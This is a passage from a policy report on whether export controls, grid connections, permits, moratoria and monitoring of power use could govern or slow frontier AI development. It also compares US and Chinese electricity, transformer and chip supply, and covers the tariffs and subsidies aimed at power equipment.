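|---|---|---|
| Control of supply | The United States and a few allies dominate both | China makes most of it and leads in several products |
| No timely replacement | China remains years behind in chips | Other makers or machines, often within one to four years |
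| AI separable from other uses | Yes, by measured performance | Rarely |
| Allies join | Partly | Partly, but more countries would have to |
| Bearable cost | Large lost sales and Chinese retaliation | Small lost sales while factories are sold out, but retaliation likely |

*Beyond Chips*, from the center-right American Action Forum, reports that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. The United States, Europe and Japan contribute 89% of the value of chipmaking equipment. According to an estimate in Feith's testimony, the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, at most 2.3% of American output.

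Officials can also single out the chips that matter for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes rules for exports to China that require applicants to report a chip's total processing performance and memory bandwidth, and to certify that it falls below set limits. Regulators could also ration computing power. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department considered licensing chips based on how much computing power a company planned to acquire, but withdrew the draft.

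Chip controls still have serious gaps. Dutch and Japanese companies continue to sell China some chipmaking tools, and estimates of smuggling range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centers, and in June 2026 Feith complained that the US government had done nothing about this remote access. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access," published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

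People also disagree about whether controls push the target to build its own industry. Feith points out that China came to dominate batteries, solar panels and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and argues that it would have pursued chips anyway. The American Action Forum notes that Western controls during the Cold War delayed Soviet technology without preventing it, and expects chip controls to have the same effect on China. Both could be right, and a delay of a few years may matter a great deal for AI. Chip controls seem able to delay China that long, but power equipment controls could not.

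### The missing proposal

There seems to be no prominent proposal to restrict exports of power equipment to slow another country's AI. The American Action Forum reviews four bills before Congress, which cover chips, chipmaking tools and remote access. Feith supports those four and two more, one on copying American AI models and one on Chinese tools in subsidized American chip factories. None of the six covers transformers, switchgear or turbines. Feith does mention transformers, but as an import risk, because American data centers might install Chinese ones that someone could tamper with.

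Some export controls imposed for military reasons also affect power equipment. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't proposes new export controls targeting China and other 'adversaries'* describes limits on 3D-printing equipment that could make parts for aircraft and missiles, including heat-resistant ceramics also found in gas turbines. The United States has long restricted technology for the hottest turbine parts for similar reasons.

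Power capacity has a small role in chip controls, as a warning sign. In May 2025 the Commerce Department advised chip sellers to look closely at any data center able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough for several thousand H100s. It also told them to be suspicious of a customer that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, since the chips may be going somewhere else.

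*AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025), the nearest thing to a strategy for exporting power equipment, recommends supplying it rather than withholding it. Collins and Bronk want the United States and its allies to finance power plants and secure data centers together in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia. By their count, companies linked to China already have positions in 147 power plants across Southeast Asia. They worry that Washington will repeat its experience with Huawei's mobile networks, when it urged other countries not to buy Chinese equipment but had no American alternative to offer.

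The best argument for controlling power equipment is that it would avoid some weaknesses of chip controls. A smuggler can hide thousands of chips in ordinary freight, but not a 400-ton transformer. Cloud companies can rent chips to users in other countries, but the data center that houses the chips needs power on site. Turbines also need new blades and other parts every few years, so their makers keep some influence after delivery. If chip controls failed, exporters might withhold equipment and parts to slow AI development in a country that had few power plants of its own and no access to Chinese equipment.

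Withholding power equipment would stop few countries from building a frontier AI campus, because most that can afford one either make the equipment, as China does, or already have enough power plants to supply the campus. A country cut off by the West could also turn to Chinese companies, which would gain the sale and decades of maintenance work. The United States and its allies would then have less influence over that country's electricity, and one more reason to fear that Beijing could switch it off.

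## Using power and construction to govern AI development

Export controls on power equipment work poorly, but a government has much more authority over its own territory. It can refuse a permit, delay a grid connection or make a factory fill another customer's order first. It could use these powers to slow frontier AI development, attach conditions to it, or just learn where it is happening. Governments could also agree by treaty to do this together.

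Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a government could achieve by controlling AI chips. It could see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems companies build and when, and enforce rules. They describe changing the overall pace of AI progress as one option, though they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable.

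### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable, concentrated

Sastry and colleagues think four properties make chips a good point of control. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from particular users, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Computing power is quantifiable, so regulators can set a limit and check it. The chip supply is also concentrated, since a few companies dominate several steps of production. The table applies the same properties to power and construction.

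| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, in large clusters | Yes | In computing power | Yes |
| Large transformers | Yes | Poorly, because utilities and factories need them too | In MVA | Not the finished units, but some parts and steel |
| Gas turbines | Yes | Poorly, because engines and fuel cells can replace them | In megawatts | Yes, but not the substitutes |
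| Grid connections | Yes, before construction starts | Yes, site by site | In megawatts | Usually one utility in each place |
| Skilled labor | Only on site | Poorly | Barely | No |

Grid connections come closest to chips as a means of governing AI development. A developer has to tell the utility where the site is and how much power it will draw, and the utility can refuse or delay that connection without cutting off other customers, such as hospitals. But the United States has about 3,000 utilities, so a developer turned away by one can try another.

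Megawatts are also a crude measure of AI development, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Labor is an even cruder measure, because a payroll doesn't show whether 1,500 electricians are wiring a frontier AI campus or a car factory.

### Federal rules for connecting large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider new rules for connecting data centers and other large users, according to the Troutman Energy Report. The proposal would have covered users above 20 megawatts nationwide, according to the anonymous legal summary *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*.

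In June 2026 FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of issuing a general rule. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the orders set no single national terms, so each operator has to justify or change its own. Linklaters, another law firm, adds that FERC may still act on utilities outside the six regions. The American Action Forum estimates that a general rule would have taken two to five years.

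FERC wants large users to connect faster. Its orders call for connections that are "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory," and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

A decision in October shows how hard it would be to use the same rules to slow AI. PJM had asked to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM was trying to keep the grid reliable, which is a grid operator's main job. A rule that delayed data centers because of the models they train would be much harder to defend under current law.

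On November 16 the grid operators filed their new proposals with FERC. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single year-long review, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, describes the changes as sweeping. A faster study would not shorten the wait for a transformer.

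States have more freedom, because they regulate most electricity sales to final customers and decide where developers can build. Texas, whose main grid is largely outside FERC's authority, requires large users to reduce their demand in grid emergencies. Unlike most permit rules, this requirement can affect data centers after they open.

### Permits, moratoria and lawsuits

Large on-site gas plants need air permits, which give regulators a way to delay a campus. But regulators judge the campus's pollution, not its AI, so a developer can usually satisfy them by switching to cleaner equipment.

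Land-use and environmental rules can stop a project for longer. In September 2026 a California judge overturned Imperial County's decision to let a developer merge several lots for a 330-megawatt data center without first reviewing the environmental effects of the whole project (Bot Mutiny, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review*, 2026). The same month, a court found that the county had too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency freeze on data centers (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026).

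Other rulings also turned on procedure:

- In Nevada, a federal administrative court temporarily revoked permission to build on public land near Boulder City (Solis 2026, *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land*).
- In Texas, a judge dismissed a suit by developers who wanted automatic approval of two projects, so Hood County could keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).
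- In Illinois, Logan County's own state's attorney declared its 12-month moratorium invalid, which let a $5 billion project move toward a vote (Olsen 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

Developers have begun to sue over local bans, claiming among other things that officials exceeded their authority or violated rights to due process and equal protection (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). A federal court largely dismissed a challenge to Nashville's moratorium by the developer DC BLOX (Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). But the judge objected partly to the developer's inconsistent account of its property rights, and the developer may sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether such moratoria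 are lawful.

New York went furthest. On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, which will last up to a year (ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). It pauses environmental permits for projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*). The environmental group Earthjustice (2026) supports the order but notes that it applies to discretionary permits, which officials may refuse, and wants the state to close any gaps that developers could use.

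New York's data center moratorium will probably slow frontier AI very little by itself. Large projects totaling over 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). That equals about 5% of the 241-gigawatt US data center pipeline, and some of the projects are not data centers. But fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, and a ban in Texas or Virginia would matter far more.

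New York is using the pause to study the effects on its grid, water, air and climate goals. A developer that satisfies the state on those points could train any model it likes. A legislature would probably have to pass a new law to attach conditions about AI safety, such as outside inspections.

### Whose order comes first

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president decide which orders American companies fill first. An agency gives a contract a priority rating, and the supplier must deliver on time even if other customers have to wait. The supplier then passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated transformer order also gets priority for core steel and bushings. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

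The act's definition of national defense includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could therefore put utilities or weapons plants ahead of AI companies, or put AI companies first if the president considered AI vital to defense. The act also gives the president little power over imports, and American factories make only about a fifth of the large transformers the country buys. An AI company that lost its place in line at a factory in Alabama could still order from South Korea.

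The government can also use the act to collect information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that made developers report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by chips). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Power for a war

Weapons plants are the most obvious candidates for priority over data centers. *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how much energy they would need in a war of about five years in the Indo-Pacific. It multiplies the weight of each material in a weapon by the energy needed to make that material, such as 25 megajoules for a kilogram of steel or 361 for a kilogram of titanium. It then multiplies the total by the number of weapons the United States would build.

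The result is 17.4 petajoules a year, about five times the peacetime baseline. Spread over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is:

17.4 × 10¹⁵ J ÷ 31.5 million s ≈ 0.55 GW

A single 1-gigawatt AI campus would use almost twice as much energy as all this weapons production. The production estimate is probably low, because it covers only some weapons and leaves out their assembly. But it also includes gas that plants burn directly, which doesn't use the grid.

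The difficulty is that many metal and chip plants are in regions where developers plan to build data centers. PJM's region has 55% of US capacity for making titanium, half for aluminum and 31% for steel. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, equal to 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Texas has nearly a third of US chipmaking capacity and 163 gigawatts of planned data centers, though developers will never build many of them.

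Factories in these regions have lost power before. During a winter storm in February 2021, three chipmakers in Texas had to shut down their plants so homes could keep electricity, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars of unfinished chips. In 2022, high power prices alone idled a large aluminum smelter in Kentucky.

CSIS wants the government to give electrical equipment that serves key factories the same legal status as equipment that serves military bases, and to speed up permits for the factories' power supply. The American Gas Foundation helped pay for the study, which may partly explain CSIS's interest in pipelines. But the case for protecting a titanium plant is strong regardless of the funding. Reserving 0.55 gigawatts would take about 4% of the capacity that US data centers probably added in 2026, so priority for defense would protect weapons production without doing much to restrain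 AI.

The government intervened more deeply before World War II, when it surveyed the country's power supply, controlled where companies built power plants and made utilities pool their electricity. These measures prevented shortages while demand rose 68% between 1939 and 1945. But they had the political support of a country preparing for war, and a plan to slow AI would probably lack that support.

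### What a substation reveals

Monitoring is easier than restriction because nobody has to go without equipment. Each kind of evidence answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | Planned capacity, often years ahead | Who will use it, since a utility may place the order |
| Application for a grid connection | Location, size and intended start date | Whether the developer will build |
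| Satellite images | Progress of construction, size of the substation and cooling equipment, on-site turbines | Which chips are inside |
| Electricity meter | Power use over time | What the chips are computing |

Together these can identify nearly every very large site. A 1-gigawatt campus takes years to build and needs a substation that no one can hide from a satellite. Epoch AI already estimates the size of such sites from outside, and a government with access to utility records could estimate it more accurately.

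Estimating what a site could train is also possible. Suppose an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The 763,000 chips that a gigawatt can support would complete 10²⁶ operations in:

10²⁶ ÷ (763,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 330,000 seconds

That is less than four days. The same campus could instead spend the whole year answering customers' questions and use just as much electricity.

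Power use might help show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, since training runs cause rapid power swings while customer demand tends to follow the time of day. But the batteries and software that smooth these swings also hide them from anyone watching the meter. Some forms of training involve generating a lot of text, which looks much like serving customers.

Proposals for verifying a slowdown therefore rely on records from inside the companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log how many chip-hours it spends on each task. In their example, a company that slows down cuts research on more capable models from 66% to 20% of its computing and devotes 51% to customers. Its electricity bill could stay the same. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard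 to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, and describes plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Auditors could check a company's logs against the site's total electricity use. If the company left out a large cluster, the site would use more electricity than the logged work required. A small cluster would be easier to hide, since the power each chip draws varies with its work. Under a treaty, inspectors could use satellites to look for undeclared campuses, then ask for logs at the declared ones and check them against power use.

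### Ways around a limit

The most basic objection to restricting power equipment is that everyone uses it. This is a good reason to restrict grid connections or permits, which apply to a particular site, rather than transformer sales. Even those restrictions would affect many people outside frontier AI, unless regulators could distinguish it from other uses of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to select what people see on social media.

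A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate its own power, as many already plan to. This weakens grid rules but doesn't remove all control, because the site still needs permits and usually a gas pipeline. An entirely off-grid campus would escape grid rules, but one that keeps a grid connection as well as its own generators remains subject to them. In December 2025 FERC found that PJM's existing rules for such customers no longer worked, because PJM's planning did not fully account for their demand (Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers and Large Loads*).

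Stopping construction also leaves existing data centers in place, and their owners can install newer chips that do more with the same power. A government could regulate these sites by making their grid connections conditional on following its rules. Disconnection would be a serious threat because idle computers are so expensive, but this policy would require a new law, and courts would want evidence that the company had broken the rules.

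Construction could also move abroad. A company that can't build in Ohio may build in a Gulf state instead, though the US government could still refuse to let it export the chips. A national limit on construction would mostly change where companies build, so slowing AI everywhere would require a treaty that included the main host countries. China would have to be one of them, because it can build without foreign power equipment.

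### Fewer than 10²⁶ operations

Better algorithms may be the most serious problem, because they reduce the power needed to train a given model. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder (凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

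A company could train such a model at a surprisingly small site. With the same assumptions as before, and 100 days (8.64 million seconds) for the training run, it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million) ≈ 29,000 chips

At 131 megawatts per 100,000 chips, about 29,000 chips would draw about 38 megawatts, which is below the 50-megawatt threshold for New York's moratorium. A site of that size could pass for an ordinary data center or a factory, and newer chips would need even less power. The 20-megawatt threshold in the Energy Secretary's proposal would have covered the site, but it would also have covered many factories.

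backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't remove the problem, since less power will probably be enough to match those models later.

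But the final training run is only part of the work. A developer also runs many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Serving millions of customers also takes a lot of power. A small site might therefore be enough to copy an advance whose method is already known, but be much less useful for making the next one.

Some algorithms also need large amounts of computing power to be worth using. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A limit on computing power would deprive developers of some of these gains, though the size of the loss is hard to estimate without data from the companies.

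### What a freeze could buy

Even a blunt limit could give governments more time to prepare. Suppose the computing power available to AI developers normally doubles each year, and algorithms make it *a* times as effective. If progress depends on the two multiplied together, it grows by a factor of 2*a* a year. If a government froze computing power while algorithms kept improving, one ordinary year of progress would take:

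1 + (ln 2 ÷ ln *a*) years

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for one ordinary year of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years |

Patel and Han (2026) report the lowest rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these give a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9 times a year. But their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

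Companies could still install better chips during a construction freeze, which would make the slowdown smaller than the formula's estimate. But researchers with less computing power would probably also find better algorithms more slowly, adding to the slowdown. On balance, a year's progress could plausibly take about a year and a half under a freeze, provided other countries joined.

A ban on new permits would not cause a delay right away, because campuses already under construction would still open over the next two or three years. A government that waited for a clear emergency would therefore be too late to use permits, and would have to limit the use of existing data centers instead. Lifting the ban would also take years to have its full effect, because developers would have to order transformers and hire electricians again. By contrast, if a government froze only chip sales, companies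 could keep building powered but empty data centers and fill them within months once sales resumed.

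## How the shortages affect competition between countries

Most governments want more data centers. China has more electricity than the United States and makes more of the equipment, so American officials and companies worry that it will build data centers faster. But China lacks the AI chips to make full use of these advantages.

### The "electron gap"

OpenAI calls China's lead in electricity the "electron gap" and warns that the United States cannot keep its AI lead if the gap persists (Yew and Wen 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Elon Musk predicts that China's computing power will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world," partly because China generates more electricity and is adding capacity much faster.

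The table compares the two countries. The new figures come from Yew and Wen; 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026); EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026); Pan's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (2026); and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

| Measure | China | United States |
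|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| Generating capacity added | About 410 GW in the year to October 2026 | 53 GW in 2025, 86 GW planned for 2026 |
| Transformers | Makes about 60% of the world's supply | Makes about a fifth of the large ones it buys |
| Share of grain-oriented steel | 56% | 12.5% |
| Share of LFP battery cells | Over 98% | Under 2% |
| Data center capacity, end of 2026 | Over 24 GW | 56 GW |

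China's lead in new capacity is somewhat smaller than it looks. About three-quarters of China's 410 gigawatts are solar and wind, which don't run all the time, and the total includes rooftop solar, which the American figure leaves out. But the remaining 100 gigawatts or so still exceed the 86 gigawatts American developers planned to add in 2026, of which 24 are batteries, which only store power.

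China also has spare generating capacity. In the first ten months of 2026, its power plants produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, about a third of the maximum and 214 hours less than a year earlier. Construction is slowing, possibly as a result, and annual growth in total capacity fell from 14.2% in April to 10.9% in October. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for adding 1,500 gigawatts, or 300 a year.

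China's data centers will need only a small part of the planned 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity. *Power Surge*, a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, puts their consumption at 166 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.7% of China's electricity, and cites projections of 300 to 600 terawatt-hours by 2030. Even the highest projection would raise their average demand by only about 50 gigawatts. The planned capacity would supply an average of 300 gigawatts even if it produced only 20% of its maximum output.

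China's lead over the United States in total electricity generation is a poor measure of which country can build AI data centers. China has four times as many people, and the United States generates about 70% more electricity per person. Developers care more about how soon a particular site can get power, and China's spare power plants and domestic equipment factories probably help with that.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

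Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the data center has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by that measure.

Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove. From this, they estimated an IT power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. They judged that three were already running because the images showed signs such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored blurs around moving fans. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation.

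The site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does roughly 76% as much work as Nvidia's H100, so the site's chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power of the three working buildings, which excludes cooling, at 170 megawatts. That works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the rate Newkirk and colleagues used, a megawatt runs 763 actual H100s, including their cooling. Huawei's chips therefore need at least 60% more electricity for the same work.

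China could easily supply the extra power. Matching Colossus 2 with the chips now at Horinger would take about 14 times the site's IT power:

14 × 170 MW ≈ 2,400 MW

China adds that much generating capacity in a few days. But it would also take about 1.5 million 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

Construction at Horinger has not been especially fast either. Each building has taken about two years, roughly as long as the whole Abilene campus, though some of that time may have been spent waiting for chips. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. The only new building under construction in August 2026 should open in February 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents. But Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers can build 100 megawatts in 12 months.

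Horinger is only one site, and Chinese companies can spread their chips over many smaller ones. But Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. National figures also point to a chip shortage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide.

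### When power would decide the contest

The computing power a country can add is limited by whichever runs out first, chips or the electricity to run them. With Nvidia's output at 25 times Huawei's, a power shortage would have to idle 24 of every 25 new Nvidia chips to make the two equal. The gap between the United States and China is smaller than that, because Nvidia sells to many countries and China also has other chipmakers and smuggled chips. Still, delays of a few months at American sites would leave most of the gap in place.

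Chip imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200s, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 uses about as much power as an H100, so three million would need about 3.9 gigawatts. American developers would struggle to find that much grid power at short notice, while China could probably spread the demand over several regions. China's electricity surplus is a reason for Washington to be more careful about chip sales, since Chinese companies could start using the chips soon after they arrived.

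China will take longer to make enough chips at home. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the processor so that data can move quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first AI chip with this design is not due until 2030.

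Power shortages could matter more after 2030. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after that date. By then, China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips, while American developers face worse power shortages. This is plausible, but China would have to solve its chip problem before the United States solves its power problem, and the new transformer and turbine factories that could ease the American shortage should be open by then.

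How much China's electricity advantage matters also depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts "transformative" systems by 2028 and argues that China has cheap energy but too few chips to compete. If that date is right, an advantage that takes effect after 2030 will come too late to decide who builds these systems first. If progress takes longer, China's factories and power plants will matter more. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the earlier date, but independent estimates support its claims about China's chip shortage.

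Cheap electricity helps China a little in the meantime. Some provinces have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. At an assumed 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, using 170 megawatts constantly costs about $74 million a year, roughly 1% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger has cost so far. Halving the bill makes inefficient chips more attractive but doesn't increase their supply.

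### Who profits from scarcity

Equipment makers profit no matter which country leads in AI. South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric increased its operating profit from about 130 billion won in 2022 to 670 billion in 2024, largely because of demand for transformers. Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy have sold years of turbine production in advance. Hitachi Energy, which Pan calls the world's largest transformer maker, is Japanese-owned, has its headquarters in Switzerland, and also exports from factories in China.

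Chinese companies are doing well too. The country's transformer exports rose 36% in 2025 to a record 64.6 billion yuan, or $8.9 billion. The average price per unit rose by about a third, so the number of transformers grew by only about 2%:

1.36 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 1.02

Chinese makers charged more or shipped larger units, and probably did both. Global Times' *Chinese companies provide reliable products, solutions to meet rising global demand* (2026) reports that transformer exports rose a further 22.5% in the first three quarters of 2026, and battery exports rose 34.8%.

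Some of this equipment goes to the United States despite the tariffs. The Coalition for a Prosperous America cites a Wood Mackenzie count of more than 8,000 "high-power" transformers that American utilities imported from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Most must be well below 100 MVA, since the United States bought only about 750 units above that size in 2019. When American utility executives visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026, about half the units on the production floor were for the United States. These imports help the United States build more quickly, but they also mean that the American AI boom is helping to pay for the expansion of Chinese factories.

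Countries with spare power can attract data centers. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 10 gigawatts, though it has much less to spare on cold winter evenings. Norway has cheap hydropower in the north, and the Gulf states have gas and sunshine. But these countries still have to import the chips, so how much they gain depends partly on American export rules.

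### What governments are paying for

The American, Chinese and European governments are all trying to increase supply. The table lists their main measures other than tariffs. RMI is the source for the first two.

| Measure | Sum | Expected result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department funds for grid equipment | $375 million | More domestic transformers, parts and materials | January 2026 |
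| US Defense Production Act decision on grid equipment | Depends partly on Congress | Power to buy equipment or finance factories | April 2026 |
| US support for the Butler steel mill | $75 million toward a $200 million project | More electrical steel | 2026 |
| US tax credit for battery cells | $35 per kWh produced | No fixed limit; output reached 20 GWh a year | Phases out from 2030 |
| US tax credit for clean energy factories | $10 billion across many industries | New plants, including some for grid equipment | Fully allocated by January 2025 |
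| China's five-year plan | Not a single fund | 1,500 GW of new generating capacity | 2026–2030 |
| Investment by China's State Grid | About 4 trillion yuan (almost $600 billion) | A larger grid, with steady orders for Chinese factories | 2026–2030 |
| EU guarantees for grid equipment makers | €1.5 billion | Easier financing for manufacturers | Announced February 2025 |
| EU Net-Zero Industry Act | No large fund of its own | EU factories able to meet 40% of the bloc's annual needs for clean technologies, including grid equipment | By 2030 |

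The American measures for transformers and steel have no clear production targets, so it is hard to judge whether they are large enough. The $375 million is less than half of what Hitachi Energy alone is investing in American grid equipment. It is also a one-time sum, whereas the battery credit pays about $700 million a year at an output of 20 gigawatt-hours. RMI wants Congress to extend this kind of credit, which pays factories for each unit they make, to grid equipment.

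Spending by China's State Grid gives manufacturers years of predictable orders, so they can build factories with less fear that demand will disappear. China also provides large direct subsidies. The battery maker CATL received more than $500 million in the first half of 2024, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. But Beijing has begun to withdraw one form of help, reducing the tax rebate on battery exports on April 1, 2026. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's battery exports reach $40bn in first five months of 2026* (2026) suggests that exporters hurried to ship before the change.

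RMI also proposes that the US government act as a buyer of last resort for transformers, which would give American factories some of the same security. AI companies could provide that security themselves by signing purchase contracts long enough for a new factory to recover its costs.

### Taxing equipment before the factories exist

The US government has also raised tariffs to encourage domestic production. According to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Makes Major Changes to Section 232 Tariffs* (2026), the administration imposed tariffs on steel and aluminum in February 2025, raised them to 50% that June, and added a 50% tariff on copper products in July. In April 2026 it set new rates of 50% for goods made almost entirely of these metals and 25% for goods made substantially of them. It also set a temporary 15% rate for grid equipment, which lasts through 2027 according to Metals Service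 Center Institute's *President Trump Announces Changes to Section 232 Metals Tariffs*.

A tariff can help a domestic factory compete. RMI estimates that American-made transformers cost 10% to 25% more than imported ones, so a 15% tariff closes the price gap for some. But American buyers still have to import most of their large transformers, and will probably pay most of the tariff on them.

Suppose the United States imports 1,200 large transformers a year at $10 million each. The tariff would cost:

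1,200 × $10 million × 15% = $1.8 billion

This amount is almost five times the Energy Department's fund for expanding supply. An AI company's share would be small. Five transformers for a 1-gigawatt campus would cost an extra $7.5 million, less than the value the campus's computers lose in one idle day. Utilities pay the same rate and pass the cost on to their customers.

Tariffs on materials partly offset the protection that American transformer makers get from the tariff on finished imports. The administration gave steel coils as an example of goods subject to a 50% tariff, and electrical steel is shipped in coils. If a very large transformer needs 160 tons of imported core steel at $3,000 a ton, the tariff adds $240,000 to the cost of building it in the United States. That is much less than the $1.5 million tariff on a finished import. The 2026 rates therefore favor American assembly more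 than the 2018 tariff did, because the 2018 tariff didn't apply to foreign cores. But the tariff on materials still raises costs for transformer makers that can't use American steel.

A transformer ordered in December 2026 with a lead time of 128 weeks will arrive around May 2029, long after the 15% tariff is due to expire, so the buyer doesn't know what rate will apply on delivery. Some of the new American plants also won't open until 2028 or 2029.

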